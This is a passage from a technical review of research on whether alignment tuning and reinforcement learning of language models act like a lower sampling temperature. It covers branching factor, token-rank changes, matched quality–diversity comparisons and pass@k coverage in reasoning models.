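where H is the entropy of the whole answer and N is its length in tokens. A model that chose evenly among three tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 3. In the Llama models they tested, tuning typically divided the branching factor by between two and five. At the start of an answer the fall could be much larger, for example from 12 to 1.2.

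Lowering the temperature could cause this kind of fall if the base model already favoured one opening. But the branching factor does not record which token is most likely, so the same fall could occur if tuning made a different token the most likely. Yang and colleagues illustrate how much the measure leaves out with two models that both have a branching factor of 2. One chooses evenly between two tokens at each of two steps, while the other chooses evenly among four at the first step and has no choice at the second. The branching factor provides good evidence for version 1 but cannot test the other versions.

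Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor of a series of models from one open training pipeline on story writing. Supervised tuning cut it from 4.05 to 2.35, and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, then lowered it only to 2.17. DPO brought it to the same value. At least in that pipeline, as in the Conjecture follow-up, reinforcement learning was not the main cause of the narrowing.

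The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, in both base and tuned models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued writing. Part of a model's certainty late in a long answer therefore comes from following its own text, not from tuning.

A low branching factor also makes a model less sensitive to the sampling settings. On science and mathematics questions, the base Llama-3-70B scored 78.0 per cent at T = 0.6 with the tail cut off and 63.5 per cent at T = 1 with the tail kept. The tuned version's score fell only from 78.5 to 75.9 per cent under the same change. A sharpened model would behave the same way, since at T = 1 it would still match a base model sampled at a lower temperature.

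Yang and colleagues suspect instead that tuning trains a model to open with stylistic words such as "Sure", which lead into text that was already predictable for the base model. To test this, they generated answers with the base Llama-3-70B, but used the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct to supply a single word wherever the large model's prediction was uncertain. Most of these words came early, and the large model's branching factor dropped soon afterwards.

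If this explanation is right, a few changed words account for much of the narrowing, and the base model's later probabilities need little sharpening. A uniform rescaling would instead keep the most likely word the same at each step and sharpen the probabilities wherever the model is uncertain. However, the small model took over exactly where the large one was uncertain, so the procedure itself may have removed some of the branching.

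### Which tokens change rank

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how often tuning changes the top-ranked token. They had a chat model answer 1,000 instructions, always choosing its top-ranked token. At every position, they gave the base model the same instruction and the answer so far, then checked how it ranked the chat model's next token.

In a comparison of Llama 2 7B with its chat version, the base model ranked the chat model's chosen token first at 77.7 per cent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 per cent. Lin and colleagues call the remaining positions "shifted". Many shifted tokens set the style of an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. Words that carried the facts were mostly unshifted. Differences were largest near the start of an answer and shrank as it went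 on. Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, tuned by supervised training alone, gave similar results.

Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that alignment tuning is superficial. The same figures contradict the temperature explanation, because an exact match requires the base model to rank the chosen token first at every position. With 77.7 per cent agreement, it fails to do so at about 45 positions in a 200-token answer. Agreement at the other positions does not show that tuning only sharpened the predictions there, since the test does not measure how far ahead the leading token is. Agreement is also easier to reach because the base model continues text that the chat model has already written. A base model can complete an answer that begins "Thank you for asking! The", but it might never have begun that way on its own.

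*Nudging* (2024) compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo, and found that their top tokens differed more often where the base model was uncertain. Lowering the temperature would not change the top token at any level of certainty. Reweighting by reward would produce this pattern, because a small difference in reward is enough to reverse the order of two options with similar probabilities. Supervised training on a new style could have the same effect.

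Later studies have applied similar tests to models trained for reasoning. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found that supervised tuning left 78.9 per cent of positions unshifted, close to the older figure, and that reinforcement learning caused smaller changes. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also found smaller changes in rank after reinforcement learning than after supervised tuning. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mainly affected logical connectives such as "But" and "So".

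*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared whole next-token distributions in a 32-billion-parameter model and found almost no change at more than 83 per cent of positions under one reinforcement-learning recipe and more than 98 per cent under another. This is compatible with a lower temperature. If a base model gives a token a probability of 99.9 per cent, lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 changes that probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a lower temperature would also mostly affect the few uncertain positions. Only the order of the tokens at those positions can distinguish a lower temperature from some other change to the model.

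## Comparing aligned and base models at matched quality or diversity

Tuning changes how the model ranks possible next tokens, which rules out an exact match (version 2), but both models may still lie on the same quality–diversity curve (version 3). Testing this requires sampling both models at many temperatures, and few researchers have done so.

### Why one temperature settles nothing

Most comparisons use a single setting for each model. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) reports a typical result for Llama 3 8B on open-ended requests. At default settings, the base model's answers were 3.15 times as diverse, measured by the number of clusters of similar answers, while the aligned model's answers scored 5.95 times as high on a reward model. Lowering a base model's temperature also raises quality and reduces diversity, so the two models may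 lie on the same quality-diversity curve. But the figures would also fit either model being more diverse than the other at equal quality.

Suppose a question has four valid answers. The base model assigns them probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and spreads the remaining 0.40 evenly over 40 nonsense answers. The aligned model assigns the valid answers 0.90, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, and spreads the remaining 0.03 over the nonsense answers.

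| | valid answers | chance that two valid answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| base, T = 1 | 60% | 65% |
| base, T = 0.5 | 97% | 44% |
| aligned, T = 1 | 97% | 14% |
| aligned, T = 2 | 56% | 50% |

The aligned model at T = 1 gives valid answers as often as the base model at T = 0.5 but is only a third as diverse, so it is worse at equal validity. When both models are sampled at T = 1, the aligned model is more valid and less diverse, which looks like a trade-off between the two. Suppose instead that the aligned model assigned the valid answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.05. At T = 1 it would still be more valid and less diverse than the base model, with a 56 per cent chance that two valid answers differ. But at equal validity it would be more diverse than the base model, for which that chance is 44 per cent.

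### How a matched test works

A matched test compares the two models' curves at equal quality or equal diversity. The curves might cross, for example if the aligned model is better when quality matters most and the base model is better when diversity matters most. Version 3 would then be false, even though neither model would be better everywhere.

The studies below use four measures:

- Yield is the number of distinct valid answers in a fixed number of attempts.
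- Self-BLEU is the average overlap in short word sequences between each answer and the other answers to the same prompt. Researchers often report 1 minus Self-BLEU, so that higher means more diverse.
- Embedding distance is the average distance between answers after a separate model has turned each one into a vector that represents its meaning.
- Hypervolume is the area of the quality–diversity plot that lies below and to the left of at least one of a model's points, measured from a fixed reference point. It reduces a whole curve to one number, so it can hide a crossing.

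The choice of quality measure also affects the result. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) compared several alignment methods at T = 0.1 and T = 1. Answers at the higher temperature were more diverse under every method. They were also less concise, by as much as 9.8 percentage points, but not necessarily less safe. A curve of quality against diversity could therefore look nearly flat if quality is measured by safety, but it would slope if quality is measured by conciseness.

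Automatic judges can fail at high temperatures, where they matter most for a matched test. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) describes trying to use GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to choose the better of two answers. When one or both answers no longer resembled natural language, neither judge reliably picked the more relevant one, even if that answer was clearly more coherent.

Some studies of mathematical reasoning match the models' entropy instead, but equal entropy does not guarantee equal variety among good answers. Part of the entropy can come from nonsense, as it did in West and Potts's trials with random numbers.

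### Counting distinct valid answers

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, wrote 22 tasks with many valid answers that a program can check, so they did not need a judge. They drew 100 answers per task from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested a third version of each, made from the base model by "spectrum tuning", which is supervised training on collections of interchangeable answers in random order, such as draws from a probability distribution or different people's replies to a survey. This training rewards a model for covering the whole range of answers.

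They first sampled every model at T = 1 with three kinds of prompt. The table shows the average yield over the three model families.

| prompt | base | instruction-tuned | spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| description of the task | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

The instruction-tuned models had twice the yield of the base models when the prompt contained only a description, but less than half when it also contained three examples. Base models need examples to establish what kind of text should come next, and without them fewer than 20 per cent of their answers were valid. More than 70 per cent of the instruction-tuned models' answers were valid under every prompt, but many were repeats. With only a description, about 5 per cent of the valid answers from the tuned Gemma and Qwen models were distinct. Comparing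 the models on a bare instruction therefore mostly measures whether the base model can identify the task.

Sorensen and colleagues then repeated the experiment at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1, 1.5, 2, 5 and 10. The highest temperatures are enough to reverse even a sharpening equivalent to a temperature of 0.2. For each of the nine combinations of model family and prompt, they plotted the share of answers that were valid against the share of those valid answers that were distinct.

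On any one task, multiplying these two shares by 100 gives the yield. Two models on the same curve must therefore have the same peak yield, whatever temperature each needs to reach it. Comparing peak yields is thus a simple test of version 3, apart from small errors due to the gaps between the temperatures tested. Spectrum-tuned models had the highest peak yield in eight of the nine combinations, all except Qwen with three examples and no description. They also extended the frontier, the set of best available trade-offs, in eight of the nine, typically where validity was high.

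Version 3 is thus false for spectrum tuning, because further training can give a base model better combinations of validity and variety than it reaches at any of these temperatures. Whether version 3 holds for ordinary instruction tuning remains unclear. Sorensen and colleagues plotted the curves for instruction-tuned models, but their analysis compares the spectrum-tuned models with the other two, and they report no numbers for base and instruction-tuned models at equal validity. The yields at T = 1 do not settle the question, because the best temperature may differ between base and instruction-tuned models.

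The ablations suggest that the training data matter. Training the base models on 3,900 sequences from ordinary capability benchmarks, which mostly have one correct answer per question, gave a yield of 21.2 with three examples and no description, almost the same as that of the instruction-tuned models. The same number of sequences from the spectrum data gave 35.5. Training on questions with a single answer may therefore be enough to cause much of the loss, without any reinforcement learning. Spectrum tuning also reversed the loss in the instruction-tuned models, raising their yield from 21.5 to 42.0, nearly the same as when it started from the base models.

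For requests whose answers no program can check, Sorensen and colleagues asked people to judge four answers per prompt from the Gemma models. With four example conversations in its prompt, the base model gave valid answers more than 40 per cent of the time. The instruction-tuned model gave valid answers more often, but the base model's answers were so much more varied that its yield was higher. This comparison also used only T = 1.

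### Matched curves in translation and summarisation

Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, report results for the base and aligned 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 at temperatures from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.2. For each task, they generated ten outputs for each of 500 inputs. They measured diversity of wording with Self-BLEU and diversity of meaning with embedding distance. They measured quality with COMET, a learned score for translations, and BERTScore, which compares a summary with a reference summary.

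They also built a series of merged models, which take their first layers from the aligned model and the rest from the base model. They varied the number of layers taken from the aligned model and sampled each merged model at T = 1.

| hypervolume (thousandths) | base, all temperatures | aligned, all temperatures | merged, all split points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, translation, wording | 11.89 | 15.98 | 43.80 |
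| Llama 2, summarisation, wording | 2.16 | 9.64 | 25.99 |
| Llama 2, translation, meaning | 7.12 | 7.71 | 17.61 |
| Llama 2, summarisation, meaning | 2.83 | 3.34 | 10.34 |
| Qwen 2.5, translation, wording | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.03 |
| Qwen 2.5, summarisation, wording | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.27 |
| Qwen 2.5, translation, meaning | 11.99 | 0.00 | 11.53 |
| Qwen 2.5, summarisation, meaning | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.85 |

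The reference point combines the lower quality and the lower diversity of the two original models at T = 1. For Llama 2, the base model had the lower quality and the aligned model had the lower diversity. The base model can therefore add to its area only if lowering the temperature improves its quality, and the aligned model only if raising the temperature increases its diversity. If both models lay on the same quality-diversity curve, their areas would be about equal.

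The aligned Llama model had the larger area in all four rows, but some of these differences are small enough that the spacing of the temperatures could explain them. If tuning were exactly equivalent to halving the temperature, the aligned model at 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 would match the base model at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, but the base model's sweep includes only 0.6 and 0.8 in that range. Measuring a curve at more points captures more of the area under it. If quality fell in a straight line as diversity rose, and both changed evenly with temperature, the aligned model's area would be 25 per cent larger even though the curves were identical.

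The aligned model's advantage in meaning was 8 per cent for translation and 18 per cent for summarisation, so the two curves may well coincide on meaning. Its advantage in wording was 34 per cent for translation, which is borderline. For summarisation, its area for wording was four and a half times as large, which the spacing can hardly explain. Sumita and colleagues tested the merged models against each original model but not the two originals against each other, so the smaller differences have no estimate of uncertainty.

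These results support version 3 for variety of meaning in one pair of models and count against it for variety of wording. The tasks limit how far the results apply. A translation that changes the meaning is usually wrong, so users seldom want much variety in translations. Sumita and colleagues also measured the diversity of stories and dialogues, where variety is more useful, but did not measure their quality, because similarity to one reference text is a poor measure of how good a story is.

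The merged models beat temperature sampling in most settings. When diversity was measured by wording, 30 or 31 of the 31 merged Llama models, depending on the task, combined quality and diversity in a way that neither original model could match or exceed at any temperature. The same was true of 21 or 26 of the 27 merged Qwen models. When diversity was measured by meaning, the merged Qwen models did no better than the base model sampled at various temperatures.

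The success of merging counts against the simplest way tuning could imitate a temperature change, which is by rescaling the final logits and changing nothing else. If tuning did only that, putting the base model's last layers back would restore the base model, but the merged models went beyond both originals. Because merging creates a third model, its success does not show whether the base and aligned models share a quality-diversity curve.

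### Variety of wording and variety of meaning

Qwen's aligned model scored below its base model on quality in both tasks. If the base model's wording had also been more varied, it would have beaten the reference point on both measures and had an area above zero. Its area was zero, so the aligned model's wording was at least as varied. The base model's outputs were more varied in meaning, so tuning reduced variety of meaning in this pair while leaving variety of wording the same or raising it.

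An aligned model might summarise an article ten times in different words but make the same points each time. Two texts with almost the same words can also make different claims. Sumita and colleagues cite earlier work that found that instruction-tuned models varied their wording more and their meaning less than their base models did, though that work compared outputs for different inputs. They also cite a study of repeated outputs for the same input, in which preference tuning reduced variety in both wording and meaning.

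This affects how to interpret a matched test, because raising the temperature mainly changes wording. An aligned model sampled at a higher temperature can reach the base model's Self-BLEU by paraphrasing itself, and the two will then seem equally diverse. This could explain why Llama's advantage is large in wording but small in meaning. For someone who wants different story ideas, the comparison of meaning matters more.

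For diversity of meaning, the Qwen result contradicts version 3, because no point on a falling trade-off curve can beat another on both quality and diversity. However, Sumita and colleagues prompted all the models without a chat template, the set of markers that label the user's and the assistant's turns. They consider this the likely reason for the aligned Qwen model's low quality. The aligned Llama model also lacked its template. The base models may have been handicapped too, because they received no examples.

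### How the chat template changes the curve

*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the template reduces variety. Five tuned models received the same instructions with and without the template, and answers were sampled at T = 1 with the least likely tokens excluded. Six of the nine tasks used 512 prompts with ten answers each, and the other three used 1,024 answers to a single request, such as one for a random news item. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. When Llama 3 8B Instruct completed short everyday stories, the average embedding distance was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

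The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so part of the narrowing that researchers attribute to tuning depends on the template. Comparing a base model without a template to an aligned model with one therefore combines the effects of tuning and the template. Sumita and colleagues left the template out for both models, which makes the prompts equal but tests the aligned model in a format it was not trained for.

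Yun and colleagues measured this cost by fine-tuning the small base model Llama 3.2 3B on instruction data with a template. The fine-tuned model solved 39.4 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems with the template and 23.9 per cent without it, below the original base model's 26.2 per cent. Removing the template therefore increased variety and reduced quality, much as raising the temperature does. An aligned model has a separate quality–diversity curve for each prompt format, so version 3 has to specify the format.

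They also tuned the same base model on the same kind of instructions without a template. This version solved 43.6 per cent of the mathematics problems, and its answers to creative-writing prompts had an average embedding distance of 0.53, compared with 0.42 for the version trained and tested with the template. It did worse at writing code, with 12.8 per cent correct compared with 16.5 per cent. On several tasks, then, changing the format improved both the quality and the variety of answers. A lower temperature cannot account for the part of the loss of variety that came from the template.

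Raising the temperature increased variety under both prompts, but by less with the template. This alone does not count against the temperature explanation, because Yun and colleagues found that the template lowered next-token entropy, and a very sharp distribution changes little when its temperature is first raised.

### Heating models until their answers break down

Another way to match quality is to set a minimum standard and see how varied each model's output can get before it falls below that standard. *Intent Factored Generation* tests base and instruction-tuned Qwen models this way, having them write reader comments on news articles at a range of temperatures. Both kinds of model received worked examples, which removes one of the usual handicaps of base models. The researchers read the comments and recorded the temperature at which they became incoherent or irrelevant to the article.

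They measured variety with "relaxed semantic entropy". A language model judges whether each pair of comments has a similar meaning, a program groups the similar ones together, and the score is the entropy of the group sizes. If comment A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go in one group even if A and C differ. Nonsense tends to form its own groups because it resembles nothing else. This raises the score, so the measure needs a minimum quality requirement.

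The instruction-tuned models had significantly lower entropy than the base models. Lowering the temperature would also do this at most settings, so the result mainly supports version 1. Version 3 predicts more specifically that both kinds of model have the same entropy just before their comments break down. The exact match in version 2 also predicts that the tuned model breaks down at 1/τ times the base model's breakdown temperature. The paper marks the breakdown points on its plots but gives no entropy values for them and does not test either prediction. Its method, which uses a high temperature for a short plan and a lower one for the text, reached higher entropy before breakdown than ordinary sampling.

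In an earlier study, *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) raised the temperature to see whether a model could stand in for a varied group of people. They asked ten models to name the colour they associated with each of 199 words, simulating 150 people per model, and to judge the similarity of animals and of politicians. They ran each model at its default temperature, between 0.7 and 1, and then at 1.5 and at 2. For the colours, they measured how far the differences between people exceeded those between one person's two answers. Human participants scored 15.8, and no model scored close to that.

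Higher temperatures raised the colour score only slightly, with a regression coefficient of 0.093, compared with 0.294 for changes to the prompt. Alignment lowered the score, with a coefficient of −0.495. In the similarity task, the coefficient for temperature was slightly negative. Some of the highest temperature settings produced so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues had to exclude those settings. They concluded that added randomness often produces incoherence rather than meaningful differences.

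However, the colour score was bound to favour prompts over temperature. At a given temperature, all 150 simulated people were the same model with the same prompt, so their answers came from a single distribution. Two people's answers therefore differ, on average, exactly as much as two answers from the same person, whatever the temperature. Only changing the prompt can make the simulated people consistently different from one another.

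The study also provides little evidence about base models. Four of its five pairs consisted of a preference-tuned model and one that had already learned to follow instructions. The only true base model, Llama 2 7B, gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues excluded it from both tasks.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of version 3 would give the base model worked examples, run the aligned model with and without its template, and use temperatures close enough together to show whether the curves cross. It would count valid answers that differ in meaning and report the uncertainty of the difference between the two models at equal validity. None of these studies does all of this. Sorensen and colleagues come closest. Their sweeps use suitable prompts and a program that checks validity, but they count answers that differ only in wording as distinct.

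The test should also cover each stage of tuning. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured diversity after every step of a controlled training pipeline and found that supervised and reward-based tuning affect next-token predictions and finished outputs differently. One stage could therefore move a model along its curve while another moves it off that curve. Comparing only the first and last models would miss this.

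## Controlled tests on models trained by reinforcement learning for reasoning

Two models are much easier to compare at matched quality on math problems. A program can check each final answer against the known solution, so no judge has to decide which answers are good, even at temperatures where judges become unreliable. Researchers also usually have the model from just before reinforcement learning, which is often a base model with no supervised tuning.

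These results may not carry over to preference tuning. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one contains no typicality bias, which could sharpen models trained on human judgements. Developers of reasoning models also often leave out the KL penalty that the tilting formula assumes. Varied endings are less desirable in these tasks than in story writing, because correct solutions to the same problem should all reach the same number.

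Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. The size of the adjustment is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an adjustment of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the problem has no effect on that round of training.

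The usual measure of variety is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, pass@k measures coverage, the range of problems a model can solve within a realistic number of attempts.

### Sharper, new and lost answers

Training can sharpen a model's answers, so that it solves a problem in, say, 90 per cent of attempts instead of 40. It can also give the model new correct answers, to problems it almost never solved before, or make it lose correct answers it used to give occasionally.

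Lowering the temperature can concentrate a model's samples on its most likely answers. It can also make other answers disappear from the samples, because a solution that starts with an unlikely step becomes even rarer. If an answer has disappeared only for this reason, raising the temperature will bring it back.

New answers are not always evidence against the temperature explanation, because lowering the temperature can make a very rare solution common. Suppose a solution needs 500 correct tokens in a row, and at each step the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.98 and a single wrong one 0.02. At T = 1 the model completes the solution about once in 24,000 attempts. At T = 0.5 it succeeds 81 per cent of the time, because it picks the wrong token much less often at each step.

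If training were exactly equivalent to lowering the temperature (version 2), the models before and after training would solve the same problems at T = 0, and the trained model's accuracy at any other temperature would equal the original model's accuracy at some lower temperature. Results that contradict either prediction need another explanation.

### Accuracy that no longer depends on temperature

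In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three small Qwen2.5 models on competition mathematics. The models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment tests whether reinforcement learning sharpens such models. Before and after training, the researchers sampled 64 solutions to each of 500 test problems at temperatures from 0 to 1.2.

Before training, raising the temperature of the 1.5-billion-parameter model made it less accurate on easy problems and slightly more accurate on hard ones. After training, accuracy hardly depended on temperature, which Qin and colleagues call "temperature distillation". This would be expected if training were exactly equivalent to lowering the temperature. For example, if training were equivalent to a temperature of 0.3, sampling the trained model between 0 and 1.2 would be the same as sampling the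 original between 0 and 0.36, where accuracy should vary much less.

Coverage did not rise significantly. The researchers measured it at each model's best temperature, so that the trained model's greater tolerance of high temperatures would not distort the comparison. Success rates improved most on problems that the model already solved fairly often, with a peak gain on the test set of about 35 percentage points for problems initially solved around 60 per cent of the time. Training made two problems in a sample of the training set solvable for the first time, but none in the test set. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from more reliable answers to problems the model could already solve.

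Qin and colleagues also had a language model classify the errors. Training greatly reduced elementary mistakes in arithmetic and logic, but not mistakes about high-school mathematics. A lower temperature would also remove careless slips, but so would training that taught the model to calculate more carefully.

GRPO can produce new answers under some conditions. The researchers also trained a small network on an artificial task that required working out a hidden sequence of actions and applying them. Reinforcement learning raised coverage substantially on this task when they removed misleading cues from the data or reduced the number of possible actions. Using four times as much training data also helped.

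### Power sampling as a substitute for training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, sharpening it without training should give similar accuracy. Karan and Du tested this with their power sampler, which receives no information about which answers are correct. They set the power to 4 and compared the results with GRPO on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| MATH500 accuracy (%) | ordinary sampling | low temperature | power sampling | GRPO |
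|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

In the two Qwen models, lowering the ordinary temperature produced 67 and 54 per cent of the improvement that GRPO did, and power sampling produced 87 and 86 per cent. These results are the best evidence that sharpening explains most of the gain in accuracy on problems of moderate difficulty.

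Sharpening whole solutions can help even when the correct answer is not the most common one. Suppose a model has one solution that reaches the right answer, with probability 0.3, and seven that reach the same wrong answer, with probability 0.1 each. Squaring these probabilities gives 0.09 for the right answer and a total of 0.07 for the wrong one, so the right answer becomes the more common one. A change in the most common final answer therefore does not rule out sharpening.

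On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, power sampling beat GRPO by 57.3 to 53.7 per cent in one Qwen model and by 62.2 to 56.1 per cent in the other. The GRPO models were at a disadvantage because they had trained only on mathematics. The margin was much larger for Phi, 73.2 to 13.4 per cent, mostly because the GRPO training run was unsuccessful and lowered the model's score from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent.

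The two methods had similar accuracy but produced different distributions of solutions. GRPO's solutions clustered tightly among those most probable under the base model, while the power sampler's were more spread out. With more than one attempt per problem, power sampling solved considerably more of MATH500 than GRPO, and with many attempts it matched the base model. A power above 4 might come closer to GRPO's concentration, but these results do not show that it would.

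### Coverage before and after training

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues compared pass@k for many pairs of base models and their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts.

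Sharpening would produce such a crossing. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 40 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent, while the trained model solves A in 90 per cent and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the trained model has the higher average accuracy, 45 per cent against 21 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

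Yue and colleagues also measured how the gap develops. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on new problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and on MATH500.

| training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 (%) | Omni-MATH, pass@256 (%) | MATH500, pass@1 (%) | MATH500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
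| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Accuracy improved most in the first 150 steps, when coverage hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy on Omni-MATH rose by only 3.2 points and coverage fell by 4.4. Much of the gain in accuracy therefore did not depend on a loss of coverage. These runs had no KL penalty. Adding a weak one left accuracy about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably, although the penalty is supposed to preserve variety.

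Comparing the problems solved before and after training shows which ones the model gained and which it lost. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those and no others. On a range of programming problems, another trained model failed to solve four that its base model had solved, and solved one that its base model had not. Some correct answers in mathematics could be lucky guesses, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. For most of these problems, they found valid reasoning in both models' samples.

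They also checked whether the base model might have written the trained model's solutions. For two AIME problems, the base model gave those solutions probabilities similar to those of its own more likely solutions. This is the result expected from sharpening, though two problems are a very small sample. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model had higher pass@k than its base throughout, so supervised training can add answers where this reinforcement learning did not.

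Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, found a similar pattern in tasks where a model has to use tools over several turns. They compared 14 base models with their developers' finished versions, whose training also includes supervised and sometimes preference tuning. This makes the results more relevant to alignment tuning in general, but they cannot show which stage caused a change. In the shopping simulation WebShop, they ran each task 128 times with Google's Gemma 4 31B:

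| share of tasks (%) | base | finished model |
|---|---|---|
| solved every time | 0.0 | 26.0 |
| solved sometimes | 87.6 | 30.0 |
| never solved | 12.4 | 44.0 |

A very low temperature would push tasks towards the same two extremes, because the model would do nearly the same thing on every attempt. Larger base models needed fewer attempts to overtake their finished versions. On WebShop, the 31-billion-parameter base model needed about three attempts, while the 4-billion-parameter base model had not overtaken its finished version after 128.

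To summarise such curves, Oh and colleagues define a "sharpening tax". They average the gap between pass@K and pass@k over all k below K, then divide by the single-attempt failure rate:

S(K) = Σ [pass@K − pass@k] / [(K − 1)(1 − pass@1)]

The tax is S(K) for the base model minus S(K) for the finished one. At K = 128, it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. S measures how much a model gains from extra attempts, not how many problems it can solve. A finished model that solved 90 per cent of tasks every time and never solved the others would have an S of zero. If extra attempts raised its base model's score to only 80 per cent, the tax would still be positive. A positive tax therefore does not by itself mean that the model lost any answers through training.

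The base models also received extra instructions and more lenient tool-calling software, which helped them greatly on some tasks but made the finished models perform worse. The comparison therefore shows what each kind of model can do in a set-up that suits it, rather than the effect of training under identical conditions.

### Raising the trained model's temperature

Lowering the temperature can lose answers, so the decisive test is whether raising it recovers them. Yue and colleagues first varied the temperature of both the base model and the trained model. The base model's performance fell above T = 1, while the trained model's stayed fairly stable. This result, like temperature distillation, is compatible with training being exactly equivalent to lowering the temperature.

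They then raised the trained model's temperature until its output had about the same entropy as the base model's at T = 0.6. On one set of competition problems, this meant raising it from 0.6 to 0.9, which increased entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. If training were exactly equivalent to lowering the temperature, the trained model would then be identical to the base model and have the same pass@k. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

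The result rules out an exact match for this pair of models. It also counts against version 4, the recovery of lost variety, although a temperature above the one that equalises entropy might have recovered more. Yue and colleagues conclude that lower entropy explains only part of the loss of coverage. Their test does not rule out sharpening of whole solutions, which a per-token temperature cannot undo.

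Measuring coverage at the same temperature for every problem may also be misleading. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) drew 1,024 solutions per problem at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, and one at T = 0. Four Qwen3 models solved somewhat different hard problems at different temperatures. Combining all the temperatures raised the share of solved problems by 7.3 percentage points compared with T = 0.6 alone, averaged over five benchmarks.

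Some of these differences must be due to chance. For example, one AIME problem had two correct solutions in 1,024 at T = 0.7 and none at T = 0.9. If the true success rate were two in 1,024 at both temperatures, 1,024 samples would contain no correct solution about 13 per cent of the time. But Wu and colleagues drew 13,312 samples at a single temperature for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, and these added no validly solved problems beyond the first 1,024. Combining temperatures added 6.7 points, so more attempts alone do not explain the gain.

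They then compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B, a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning. Across all temperatures tested from 0 to 1.4, with 128 attempts at each, Qwen3-4B solved 27 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, as many as Polaris-4B solved at T = 1.4. At any single temperature, Qwen3-4B solved slightly fewer. Polaris-4B solved one problem that Qwen3-4B missed at every temperature, and missed one that Qwen3-4B solved.

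This loosely supports the temperature explanation, because changing only the temperature gave the earlier model the same overall coverage. But reaching that coverage took many temperatures, whereas version 2 requires one. Qwen3-4B was also already a finished reasoning model, so the comparison concerns only the effect of further reinforcement learning.

### Whether samplers reach the power distribution

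Power sampling supports the sharpening hypothesis only if the samplers actually sample from the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that practical samplers do not reach that distribution and instead search for probable solutions.

As the power increases, Karan and Du's method of repeated revision accepts almost any revision that makes the text more probable and rejects almost any other, so it settles on one solution and stops exploring. Power-SMC develops many partial texts in parallel and copies the more promising ones, but it can concentrate on too few of them. In a run with 64 partial texts, about eight held nearly all the weight within 64 tokens, and the texts that survived to the end had only six distinct beginnings.

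A much simpler search did almost as well as Power-SMC. It generates several texts at a low temperature, and every 64 tokens it keeps the most probable ones and copies them. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 70.0 per cent of MATH500, compared with 70.6 per cent for Power-SMC, 63.1 per cent for ordinary low-temperature sampling and 39.0 per cent for ordinary sampling. The base model's probabilities are clearly useful for finding correct solutions, but a sampler's benchmark score does not measure how well the power distribution itself would do.

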